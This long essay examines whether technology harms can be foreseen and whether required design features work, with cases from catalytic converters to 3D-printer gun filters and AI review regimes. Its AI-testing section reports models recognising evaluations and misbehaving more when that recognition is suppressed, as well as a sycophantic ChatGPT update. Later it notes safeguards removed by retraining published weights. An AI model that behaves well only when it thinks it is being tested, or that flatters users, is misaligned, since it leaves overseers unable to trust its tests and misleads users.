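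Mirror life was still "strictly hypothetical" in July 2026, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) also called the organisms hypothetical and reported a possible way to detect them. Some researchers who expect that people will eventually be able to build mirror bacteria are campaigning for a ban or heavy restrictions, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026).

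Ireland quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that almost everyone agrees creating mirror life is a very bad idea, but finds that preventing it is proving difficult. One reason is that mirror molecules might lead to better medicines. Some of the tools that would make these molecules cheaply, such as a mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery, would also bring scientists closer to creating a whole mirror organism. Scientists therefore have to decide how far this research may go.

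Asilomar's gradual approach is much harder to apply to mirror bacteria. Researchers in the 1970s could start with weak strains under strict containment and relax the rules as results came in. To test a whole mirror bacterium, somebody would first have to build one, and if it escaped it might be impossible to recall. Under Gans's rule, the estimated chance of harm would never change while nobody built one. But experiments on mirror proteins and immune cells can change that estimate, so the assumption that people can learn without use is more realistic in this case.

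Restraint disrupts little at present, since no company sells mirror bacteria and nobody depends on them. Caution is therefore reasonable even if the danger is uncertain. But this doesn't show that the warning was a successful forecast, and if the restrictions hold, nobody may ever find out whether it was right.

### What tests of AI models catch

AI developers test a model before release mainly to learn whether it can do something dangerous and whether it tends to misbehave. Capability tests are most informative when the model succeeds. In April 2026 Anthropic's tests showed that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. The company did not release the model generally, but gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems. A failure would have been less informative, because a user with better tools or more patience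 might have succeeded later.

Tests of a model's behavior can miss a fault that nobody thought to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly wrong, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Wide use had revealed the problem, as Gans would expect, and the company could easily correct it because the model ran on its own computers.

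Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. In February 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misbehaviour. However, the model's written reasoning referred so often to the possibility of being in a test that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without much more work. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by a panel of experts, also concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

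An experiment on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, suggests that recognising a test can affect how a model behaves, though a model that recognises one may still behave the same way elsewhere. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity they had linked to recognising artificial situations, the model misbehaved more often in some cases.

Gans's formula gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being harmful, and a test exposes half of harmful models. Passing the test lowers that chance to about 18%. But if harmful models recognise the test in three cases out of five and behave well whenever they do, the test exposes only a fifth of them, and passing it lowers the chance only to about 26%.

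No one yet knows how well these tests predict harm overall. AI has no equivalent of the study by Downing and colleagues, which followed every drug approved in a ten-year period. Such a study would be harder to do for AI because developers change their models often and may replace one within a year, whereas the first safety event typically took 4.2 years to appear among the affected drugs. A model may also behave differently depending on the tools and instructions a customer adds after release.

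### Nordmann's objection

Some critics think that trying to foresee a technology's effects can itself do harm. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann argues that people who try too hard to imagine the future may become worse at noticing the present. His example is fracking, which cracks rock underground to release oil or gas. Policymakers and technology assessors expected the latest scientific advances to determine how the world would get its energy, so fracking, an old idea, surprised them.

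Nordmann, a philosopher, has no objection to preparing for events that resemble past ones and could happen in the world as it is. Firefighters train for a plane crash at a nuclear plant, and learner drivers expect a child to run after a ball. He thinks predicting a technology's effects on a future society is different, because by then people will have adjusted their values to the technology. A forecaster who judges it by present values is deciding on behalf of people whose lives are hard to imagine.

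He would instead examine what research programmes promise today and how similar promises turned out in the past. He also welcomes imagined societies as long as people treat them as proposals to accept or reject, without asking how likely they are. People debating genetically selected children, for instance, could ask whether a society that had them would be a good one.

Guston, the advocate of anticipatory governance, replied that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future to concentrate on the present may help perpetuate present injustices. The philosopher Rebecca Roache defended speculation, arguing that thought experiments are speculative too. Nordmann answered that a thought experiment is openly hypothetical and does not claim to prepare anyone for the future.

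Experiments can also replace some of the speculation with data. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, recommend having volunteers respond to a simulation of a technology that does not exist yet, while researchers vary its features. In their own studies of driverless cars, people as citizens wanted the cars to save as many lives as possible, but they preferred to buy cars that put passengers first. Other researchers found about a decade ago that people cooperated less with a well-meaning machine than with another person, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. Automated agents are now common enough for researchers to check whether that result holds outside the laboratory.

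Rahwan and colleagues admit that such experiments face serious problems. Unlike ordinary experiments, they try to predict behaviour in a world that researchers cannot observe and that may never exist. People often predict their own feelings poorly even in familiar situations, and volunteers may be even worse at predicting how they would feel about an unfamiliar machine.

The history of driverless cars gives Nordmann some support. Early public debate gave much attention to whom a car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash. When driverless taxis reached San Francisco, city officials complained that the taxis were blocking fire engines. In 2023, California suspended one operator's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into the car's path. Paying more attention to how emergency crews work might have been more useful than collecting millions of answers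 to questions about hypothetical crashes.

Fracking and driverless taxis show that forecasters can concentrate on the wrong thing, but not that they would have noticed the right one if they had stopped speculating. Nordmann's own distinction also leaves room for some early warnings, such as the case against mirror bacteria, which depends on how chemistry and immune systems work now and not on guesses about what future people will value. His objection is much stronger against confident predictions of how a technology will change work, friendship or politics in thirty years.

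### A record of forecasts

Famous cases cannot show how well people foresee effects, because historians remember the warnings that came true and the promises that failed. A fair record would begin before release and cover every product of a given type, including those nobody worried about. For each product, forecasters would name a harm, the people it would affect, a date and a probability. Independent researchers would later look equally hard for each harm, since the cancer drug study suggests that people find more when they are required to look.

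A standard way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose 30 out of 100 technologies prove harmful. A forecaster who gives each one a 30% chance of harm scores 0.21 on average without distinguishing the harmful ones from the rest. A second forecaster gives 40 of them a 60% chance and the other 60 a 10% chance. If 24 of the first group and six of the second prove harmful, the second forecaster's average score is 0.15. If forecasters consistently did that much better than 0.21 over many products, they would have shown real foresight. If they did no better than 0.21, the case for early action would have to rest on limited trials and on keeping products correctable.

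The record would also have to include when evidence of each harm first appeared and how many people were using the product by then. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption would be closer to the truth if most of the evidence came from laboratories and small trials, while Gans's would be closer if it usually came after millions of people had adopted the product. The answer may well differ between poisons and social media, so a single average for all technologies would not be very useful.

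If a warning leads to a ban, the ban makes it hard to find out whether the warning was correct. Forecasters could partly avoid this problem by also predicting things that researchers can check without releasing the product, such as how strongly immune cells react to a mirror protein. If one country bans a product and another allows it, forecasters could predict its effects in the country that allows it.

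## Do required features change technologies, and at what cost?

Foreseeing a harm is useful only if someone can get the product changed. Design requirements have sometimes changed products, but governments have also required features that industry could not build or that nobody would buy. The most ambitious requirements are *technology-forcing standards*, which existing products cannot meet. Governments set them to make industry develop the technology needed to comply.

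Manufacturers may fail to add the required feature, or they may add it without reducing the harm. Even a rule that works raises prices or keeps some products off the market.

### Exhaust fumes and the catalytic converter

In 1970, the US Congress tried technology forcing on cars by amending the Clean Air Act. The amendments required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. No car on sale came close to meeting these limits. The law limited exhaust emissions and let engineers decide how to comply. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, then president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, supported the law because buyers would not choose to pay more for a cleaner car.

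Most carmakers chose the catalytic converter, a ceramic block coated with metals such as platinum that help turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Inventors had built converters in the 1950s, so the industry had a promising device to develop. The government could help by requiring the unleaded fuel that converters needed.

The carmakers still missed every deadline.

| Pollutant | Original model year | Model year the 1970 limit took effect |
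|---|---|---|
| Unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | From 1994, after a looser limit in 1981 |

The government could hardly ban nearly all new cars, and the carmakers knew it. The law allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the limits for one year if the carmakers could not meet them. To use this power well, the agency had to find out what was possible, but the carmakers had the best information. They could not pool it, because the Justice Department had accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls and a 1969 settlement barred them from sharing research on the subject. Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, describes the result as an information vacuum, in which the EPA made its own technical assessments and held hearings between 1972 and 1975.

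The ban on sharing research had an advantage too. Suppose the research needed to meet a standard costs each carmaker 200. If every carmaker fails, the government postpones the deadline and nobody loses sales. If one succeeds, the deadline stands and each of the others loses 1,000. A carmaker should pay for the research whenever it thinks a rival has more than a one in five chance of succeeding. If carmakers could agree to go slowly, that chance would be close to zero. Honda built a cleaner-burning engine that passed government tests against the 1975 limits without a converter, which made it harder for larger companies to argue that the limits were impossible to meet.

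When the EPA granted the first delay in 1973, it set interim limits strict enough that most American cars of the 1975 model year had converters anyway. The law missed its own deadlines, but it put converters into millions of cars within five years. Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) describes today's cars as 99% cleaner than those of 1970 and gives much of the credit to the converter and to California, which used its power to set stricter limits than the rest of the country.

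That figure describes individual cars. Americans now drive nearly three times as far in total as they did in 1970, so if every car were 99% cleaner per mile, total emissions would have fallen by about 97%. Official measurements also come mostly from laboratory tests, and manufacturers can cheat on them. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could detect an official test and reduce emissions during it. Some of the American models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust from moving cars.

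In a 1997 review, the EPA estimated that the Clean Air Act had cost about $0.5 trillion between 1970 and 1990 and produced about $22 trillion in benefits. The agency was judging its own work, and cars account for only part of each figure. But even if the true benefits were a tenth of the estimate, they would be more than four times the cost.

A strict rule could speed up work on a device that nearly existed, but California had less success when the technology was further away. In 1990 it ordered large carmakers to make 2% of the cars they sold there in 1998 emission-free, rising to 10% in 2003. In practice this meant electric cars, and the batteries of the time gave them a short range. The state dropped the early targets in 1996, after six years of pressure had not produced a good battery.

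### Tests on children and tests on paper

The standard for child-resistant lighters needed no comparable postponements, because inventors had already built lighters that could pass. The standard's effect on fires was harder to establish, because fires would probably have declined without it as fewer Americans smoked and more had smoke alarms.

To separate the effect of the lighter standard from that of a decline in smoking, Smith, Greene and Singh (2002), who evaluated the standard on behalf of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, used older children as a comparison group. The standard is meant to stop children under five, while many older children can work a child-resistant lighter. A decline in smoking would leave fewer lighters within reach of both groups. Between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, fires that under-fives started with lighters fell by 58% relative to those that older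 children started. They estimated that the standard prevented 3,300 fires and 100 deaths in 1998 alone.

This is strong evidence for a safety rule, though again the evaluators worked for the agency that wrote it. The comparison understates the benefit if stiffer lighters also stop some five-year-olds, and overstates it if parents of toddlers became more careful for other reasons. The cost looks modest either way. If Americans buy half a billion disposable lighters a year, an extra 20 cents each would cost them $100 million, or about $1 million for each death prevented, not counting the injuries and damage to homes also prevented.

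The evidence for self-extinguishing cigarettes, which every American state requires, is weaker. Fires started by smoking materials killed about 540 people in American homes in 2010, according to *Association between fire-safe cigarette legislation and residential fire deaths*, so the potential benefit was large. *The Impact of Reduced Fire Risk Cigarettes Regulation on Residential Fire Incidents* reviews several studies that found fewer fires or deaths after such laws, but it also cites Bonander and colleagues, who found no significant effect on fire deaths across the fifty states. Some researchers suspect that the altered cigarettes give off more carbon monoxide and tar, though toxicology studies have not found a significant difference.

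The official tests may partly explain the difference between cigarettes and lighters. In the cigarette test, a laboratory places lit cigarettes on layers of filter paper, and a brand passes if no more than a quarter of them burn their full length. A cigarette that goes out on filter paper may still set fire to a sofa. The lighter test has children try to operate the lighter, so a pass is better evidence that the safety feature will stop them at home.

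### Lasers that blind

Governments can also prohibit a feature. By the early 1990s, several countries were developing portable lasers that could permanently blind a soldier from a distance. Sweden had proposed a ban as early as 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. States meeting in Vienna adopted a ban on 13 October 1995.

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed" to permanently blind people who are looking with the naked eye or through ordinary glasses. Member states may not transfer such weapons to anyone. They may keep lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even if these sometimes blind people by accident, but they must take feasible precautions to avoid blinding anyone. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that states may still produce the prohibited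 weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the protocol also permits stockpiles and does not provide for inspections.

There is still no confirmed case of an army using a blinding laser weapon in war. This absence of confirmed cases is the only evidence that armies have obeyed the ban. It has some value, because a battle that left many soldiers blind would be hard to conceal, but nobody has checked what armies hold in storage. It is also slightly uncertain whether the ban came before any use. In 1995 Inter Press Service mentioned unsubstantiated reports of laser weapons in the Iran-Iraq war and the former Yugoslavia. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, nevertheless called the blinding laser only the second weapon that states had prohibited before its use on the battlefield, after the exploding bullet in 1868.

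The ban on blinding lasers probably helped to end a minor type of weapon before anyone depended on it. The United States resisted restrictions until late 1995, and its army was developing a rifle-mounted laser until it cancelled the project that October. A Chinese company was advertising a portable blinding laser at arms fairs that year and later stopped making it. Armies might have neglected these lasers even without a ban, since SIPRI considers their military usefulness limited.

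Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, have been much harder to restrict. States discussed them in Geneva for 13 years before agreeing, on 21 November 2026, to start developing rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that states have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

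Armies expect much more from autonomy than they did from blinding lasers. A drone that steers itself can keep flying when the enemy jams its radio link, and some drones in Ukraine already fly the last stretch to a target without a pilot. Autonomy is also difficult to define in a way inspectors can check. They can measure whether a laser is powerful enough to destroy a retina, but whether a drone waits for a human order or attacks by itself depends on its software, which its owner can change overnight.

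### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to give callers strong encryption while preserving access for the authorities. Encrypted telephones were becoming affordable, and the police feared they would no longer be able to listen to calls, even with a warrant. Users had good reason to avoid a chip that gave the authorities access to their calls.

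Each chip had its own serial number and secret key. The government would split the secret key into two parts and store each with a different agency. When two people began a call, their telephones agreed on a new key for that conversation. The chip encrypted a copy of the conversation key with its secret key and sent it along the line with the serial number, in a short block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Police tapping the line could read the serial number. With a warrant, they could then obtain both parts of the chip's secret key, decrypt the conversation key and listen to the call.

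The receiving telephone would not decode the call unless the block passed a check. But the check relied on a number only 16 bits long, so a random block had one chance in 65,536 of passing. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a computer could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. Two people could then use the government's encryption for a conversation the police could not decrypt.

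The government could have fixed this flaw with a longer check, but it had no similar fix for the lack of customers. Nobody had to buy a Clipper telephone, and free encryption software that gave the authorities no access was already circulating. A criminal careful enough to encrypt calls could choose an alternative. Independent experts could not fully examine the encryption method because it was secret, and foreign buyers had little reason to trust a product whose keys American agencies held. Civil liberties groups and much of the computer industry opposed the project. Few customers other than the government bought the telephones, and it was defunct by 1996.

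Clipper was a voluntary standard that officials hoped to spread through government purchases. In 1994, by contrast, Congress passed a law requiring telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order could tap calls. The companies complied, though late, and Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for the changes. A few large companies controlled the networks, and customers could not remove the feature from a telephone exchange. The law did not require the companies to break encryption that customers added themselves.

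The harm from the added access appeared much later. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had entered several telephone companies' networks and copied some information related to court-ordered surveillance. Opponents of Clipper had warned that others could exploit access built for the police.

### Drugs, devices and apps that never arrived

The price of a stiffer lighter is easy to observe, but nobody can count the products that a rule prevented. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure that kind of loss. He studied a 1962 law, passed after the thalidomide disaster, that required American firms to prove that a new drug worked. They already had to show that it was safe.

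Peltzman found that more than 40 new chemical compounds a year reached American patients in the decade before the law, and about 16 a year afterwards. He used the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size to predict that the rate would have stayed close to its old level without the law, so he attributed the whole decline to it. He weighed the lost drugs against the money patients saved by not buying useless ones, but thought this saving was small because doctors soon stopped prescribing drugs that did not work. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on all prescription drugs.

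Critics disputed both sides of Peltzman's calculation. The number of new drugs had been falling since the end of the 1950s, before Congress acted. FDA officials argued that the number of important new medicines had fallen much less than the total. Doctors may have been worse at spotting ineffective drugs than Peltzman assumed. After experts reviewed more than 3,000 products that had entered the market before the law, the FDA eventually judged about three in ten ineffective, though many had been on sale for years.

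Comparing countries helps separate the law's effect from the general decline. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs produced per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States over the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the causes of the British decline also reduced American output threefold, the American law might account for the remaining factor of two. Britain tightened its own controls during the decade, so the comparison could understate the effect of regulation. Peltzman was probably right that the law reduced the supply of new drugs, but wrong to blame it for the entire fall.

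Ariel Dora Stern (2017) found a delay that regulators could shorten without lowering their standards. She studied high-risk medical devices, such as heart implants, which US makers must get approved before sale. The first company to seek approval for a new type of device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the companies that followed, which implies waits of about 28 and 21 months. By her rough estimate, the extra delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market. Small firms were less likely to go first, perhaps because they could less easily afford to wait.

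Stern found little connection between how long new devices took to be approved and how technically novel they were. Approval became considerably faster after the regulator published objective guidelines on what evidence it wanted, so much of the delay seems to come from uncertainty about the procedure. The standard for lighters avoided this problem because it specified how many children could operate a lighter before it failed the test. Regulators can't always write such a test for a technology that is still changing, and a premature guideline could favour the designs they already know.

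The largest estimate of products lost to required features concerns software. From 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required app developers to ask users' permission before using their data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and gave users the right to see, correct and erase their data. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that European apps became less intrusive, as intended.

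But the GDPR also seems to have reduced the number of apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of them and that half as many new ones arrived in the following quarters. Using an economic model, they estimated that app use and the benefit to users would both be about a third lower in the long run.

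The loss is so large partly because developers can rarely predict which apps will become popular. Suppose one new app in a thousand becomes a great success, and nobody can predict which. If the number of new apps falls from 100,000 to 50,000, users lose about 50 of 100 successes. If developers could predict success, they would still release most of the promising apps and abandon the rest, and users would notice little difference.

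The estimate of app departures is doubtful because the study has no comparison group of apps unaffected by the law. This makes the law's effect hard to separate from other changes in the store at the time, such as Google's requirement, starting in August 2018, that new apps support a recent version of Android. Many of the apps that disappeared may also have had few users. Janßen and colleagues do not put a value on the added privacy, so someone who values it enough could accept all their figures and still support the law.

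### When requirements work

| Feature that governments wanted | Could industry supply it? | Who had a reason to defeat it? | Could people get a version without it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner exhaust | Nearly | Some drivers, to use cheaper leaded fuel | Only by keeping an old car or tampering | Large reduction, years late |
| Child-resistant lighter | Yes | Some adult smokers | Not legally, but matches were available | Fewer fires |
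| No blinding lasers | Yes | Armies, for a small advantage | Yes, by building one in secret | No confirmed use |
| Police access to encrypted calls (Clipper) | Yes, with a flaw | Anyone with something to hide from the police | Yes, free | Failed |
| Electric cars by 1998 | Not at a price many would pay | Carmakers and petrol companies | Yes, almost any other car | Postponed |

User resistance explains more of these results than engineering difficulty does. Clipper was technically simpler than making an engine 90% cleaner, but the people it targeted could choose which telephone to buy. Child-resistant lighters are meant to stop toddlers, who do not buy lighters. Some American drivers ruined their catalytic converters by using leaded petrol, but most had little to gain from this, and the rule worked despite the minority who evaded it.

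A government also needs the power to refuse products that lack the feature. Governments had this power over lighters and telephone exchanges, but not over encryption software that anyone could copy. Even then, the threat of refusal is believable only if enough makers can comply. It helps if at least one company expects to profit from compliance, as Honda and the makers of catalytic converters did. If no company can meet a standard, the government usually has to postpone it, as California did with electric cars.

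Requirements cost less when officials publish a clear test, but the test can measure the wrong thing. Exhaust limits let engineers find better methods, whereas a law requiring a particular converter might have kept Honda's engine off the market. Independent checks after sale are still necessary, since Volkswagen's cars passed the official tests but exceeded the limits on the road.

These cases are famous and may not be typical, so they can't show how often requirements succeed. Suppose governments impose 100 demanding rules, of which 20 work well and 80 do little. If historians cover half of the successes and a tenth of the disappointments, readers will learn of ten successes and eight failures and conclude that more than half of such rules work, when only one in five does. If journalists prefer to cover failures, readers could instead underestimate the success rate. The cases also leave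 out rules that legislators never passed because an industry convinced them that compliance was impossible, and rules too recent to judge, such as the EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps.

The conditions in the table have the same weakness, since they come from the results they are supposed to explain. A fairer study would take every design requirement that one agency imposed over twenty years, record in advance how difficult each one was, and measure the harm years later against a comparison group, like the older children in the lighter study. Where states adopt a rule at different times, as they did with cigarettes, researchers can compare states that have the rule with states that don't have it yet.

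### Printers that refuse to make guns

Two American laws from 2026 will test these conditions on a new case. 3D printers build objects from digital designs, and some people use them to make guns or gun parts. These guns usually have no serial number, and their makers avoid a licensed dealer's background check. New York enacted a law in May that could require new printers to detect and refuse gun designs. California's governor signed a similar bill, AB 2047, on 26 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026).

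The proposed software would compare each design with a library of known gun parts and reject close matches. In an Associated Press article on the New York law (Lieb, 2026), a company that develops shape-matching software says the method is ready for this use. Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing supports the laws but expects criminals to alter their designs or print elsewhere. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that a stricter filter would also block harmless objects, such as pipes or an S-shaped wall hanger that resembles a part for converting a gun into a machine gun.

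Because gun designs are rare, software that blocks them can reject far more harmless objects than gun parts. Suppose 3D printers check a million designs, of which 100 are for gun parts, and the software catches 95% of those while wrongly rejecting 1% of everything else. It would stop 95 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects. Reducing wrong rejections to one in 10,000 would cut that to about 100 harmless objects, which people might tolerate. But the software would still catch a smaller share of gun parts once people learned to disguise their files or divide a part into pieces.

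Many colour copiers and image programs refuse to reproduce banknotes, which suggests that a similar feature can work for 3D printers and guns. However, central banks print special patterns on their notes so that machines can recognise them, while people who design guns for home printing have no reason to mark their files and can keep changing them. Stevenson (2026) argues in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* that reliable detection is impossible because gun parts often have the same shapes as other parts. He expects that if a printer accepts a toy-like hand drill, designers will make guns that look like drills. He may be too confident that no software could catch common designs, but he is right that the user would be working against the software.

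New York's legislators anticipated some of these difficulties. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) requires officials to assemble experts in printing, computer security, firearms and other fields, who have a year to recommend performance standards and safeguards against circumvention. The state need not issue rules while the experts consider the technology infeasible. Otherwise, officials have nine months to write them. The law also covers computer-controlled machines that cut parts out of solid material, and it lets the state build a library of gun designs that developers can use to test their software.

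CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) records that California's first drafts set fixed dates, the last of which was March 2029 for a ban on selling 3D printers without software that blocks gun printing. The drafts would also have made it a crime to disable the software to make guns. An amendment moved the ban to December 2029, and legislators later dropped both the fixed dates and the new crime. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), makes the requirement depend on ASTM International, a private standards organisation, publishing a standard showing that the technology is feasible. Existing machines are exempt, according to Morales's *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (2026), so people who want an unrestricted printer could look for an old one.

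It will also be hard to tell whether the laws reduce crime. American police submitted about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, but the federal report that Lieb cites does not specify how many were printed. Police would need to start recording this before the rules take effect, much as investigators studied lighter fires before the 1994 standard. The laws may also face constitutional challenges. Syracuse Law Review's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* raises the unsettled question of whether a gun's digital design is more like protected speech or a weapon component.

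As of December 2026, neither law requires any printer to block anything. California's Department of Justice must begin checking for an ASTM standard by 1 July 2027. If a suitable one exists by then, the department will have up to two years to publish its own rules, and manufacturers will have another year to comply, so the requirement could start as late as mid-2030. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department may stop checking.

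## Can governments review general-purpose AI before release?

A general-purpose AI model can write programs, draft contracts, tutor children and answer medical questions, so a government that wants to review it before release must first decide which uses to examine. Drug regulators have an easier task because they approve each medicine for particular conditions. Software that blocks gun printing also has a narrower task, since it has to recognise only one kind of forbidden object.

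AI developers also discover much of what a model can do only after training it. Engineers deliberately give a lighter a stiff switch, but a model can learn to break into computers from its training data without anyone programming that ability. Developers test models after training, but the tests can miss abilities or give misleading results when a model detects that it is being tested.

The product also keeps changing after release. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave a small number of organisations access to Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. Fable's main safeguards include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic can replace the classifiers without retraining the model,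 and customers can connect the model to tools that nobody tested it with. If a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced, anyone can retrain it and remove a feature that a reviewer insisted on.

Some governments therefore review a particular use, some a sample of answers, some the model itself, and some only the developer's paperwork.

| Regime | What must happen before release | Can officials refuse? |
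|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | The maker checks the system against the law, usually without an outside examiner | Not usually, but they can order a withdrawal |
| EU, general-purpose models | The developer prepares documents and, for the most powerful models, tests for serious risks and reduces them | No, but they can order a withdrawal |
| China, services for the public | The provider completes a security assessment and files it with the regulator | Yes |
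| United States, federal | Nothing by law, though developers may give agencies up to 30 days' access | Not through a licence, but export controls have had a similar effect |
| California | The developer publishes a safety framework and a report on the model | No |

### Europe's postponed checks

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on particular uses. Its high-risk category includes software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or scores borrowers, and AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. Before selling such a system, the maker must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the listed uses, the maker does this check itself, signs a declaration and enters the system in an EU database.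 An independent body examines some biometric systems and the products that already needed outside approval.

This arrangement handles the many uses of a general-purpose model by making someone responsible for each risky use. A company that builds a recruitment service on another firm's model has to assess the service. An employer who turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants can become subject to the same duties.

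None of these checks is compulsory yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Some firms may have changed their products in preparation, but no regulator has yet stopped a system for failing a conformity assessment under the Act.

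Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025. They must document each model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice also send the Commission a safety report at about the time of release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The Commission does not approve models in advance, but since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers and order them to withdraw a model.

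These duties have produced a lot of documentation, but the clearest European cases of changed or delayed AI products come from data protection law. In March 2023, when ChatGPT was already available in Italy, the country's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about a month, then restored it with an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. In June 2024 Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant after a request from the Irish regulator, and released a more limited version nine months later. Neither case depended on a test of what the model could do.

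The Act's newest rule is closer to a design requirement. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI "nudification" apps, which make a photograph of a clothed person look like a nude, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexualised images of women and children on a large scale. X restricted the feature after a public outcry, months before the ban existed, so the ban, like the lighter standard, was a late response to a known harm.

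The ban is three days old, so it is too early to tell whether it works. It has a clearer target than most rules for general-purpose AI, and app stores and payment companies can help enforce it. But the people who want these images are the users themselves, and some can run a downloaded image model at home. In that respect they are more like the customers who avoided the Clipper chip than the toddlers who can't work a child-resistant lighter.

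### China's question banks

China has required review before public launch since August 2023. A company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the company has to wait for the regulator to accept the filing before launching. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

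A technical standard issued in February 2024 set numerical requirements for the assessment. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from discrimination and commercial secrets to content that undermines "core socialist values". It then tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

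Like the American test for lighters, the standard lets the maker choose how to meet it. It deals with a model's many uses by sampling answers instead of listing uses. But sampling detects forbidden sentences much better than dangerous abilities, since a model can give 1,000 acceptable answers and still be able to hack into a bank.

There is good evidence that the Chinese system delays and changes products. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie to the press in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until the end of August, when the first approvals came through. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing companies' models with batches of questions, and that developers were filtering training data and adding systems to replace unacceptable answers. Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Companies had to censor online services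 long before this rule, so review is not the only cause of these refusals, but companies must now show in the assessment that their censorship works.

The changes last only as long as the company controls the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. The following month the American company Perplexity released a version retrained to answer the questions R1 avoided. A company anywhere could remove a safeguard against hacking in much the same way.

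### Thirty days in Washington

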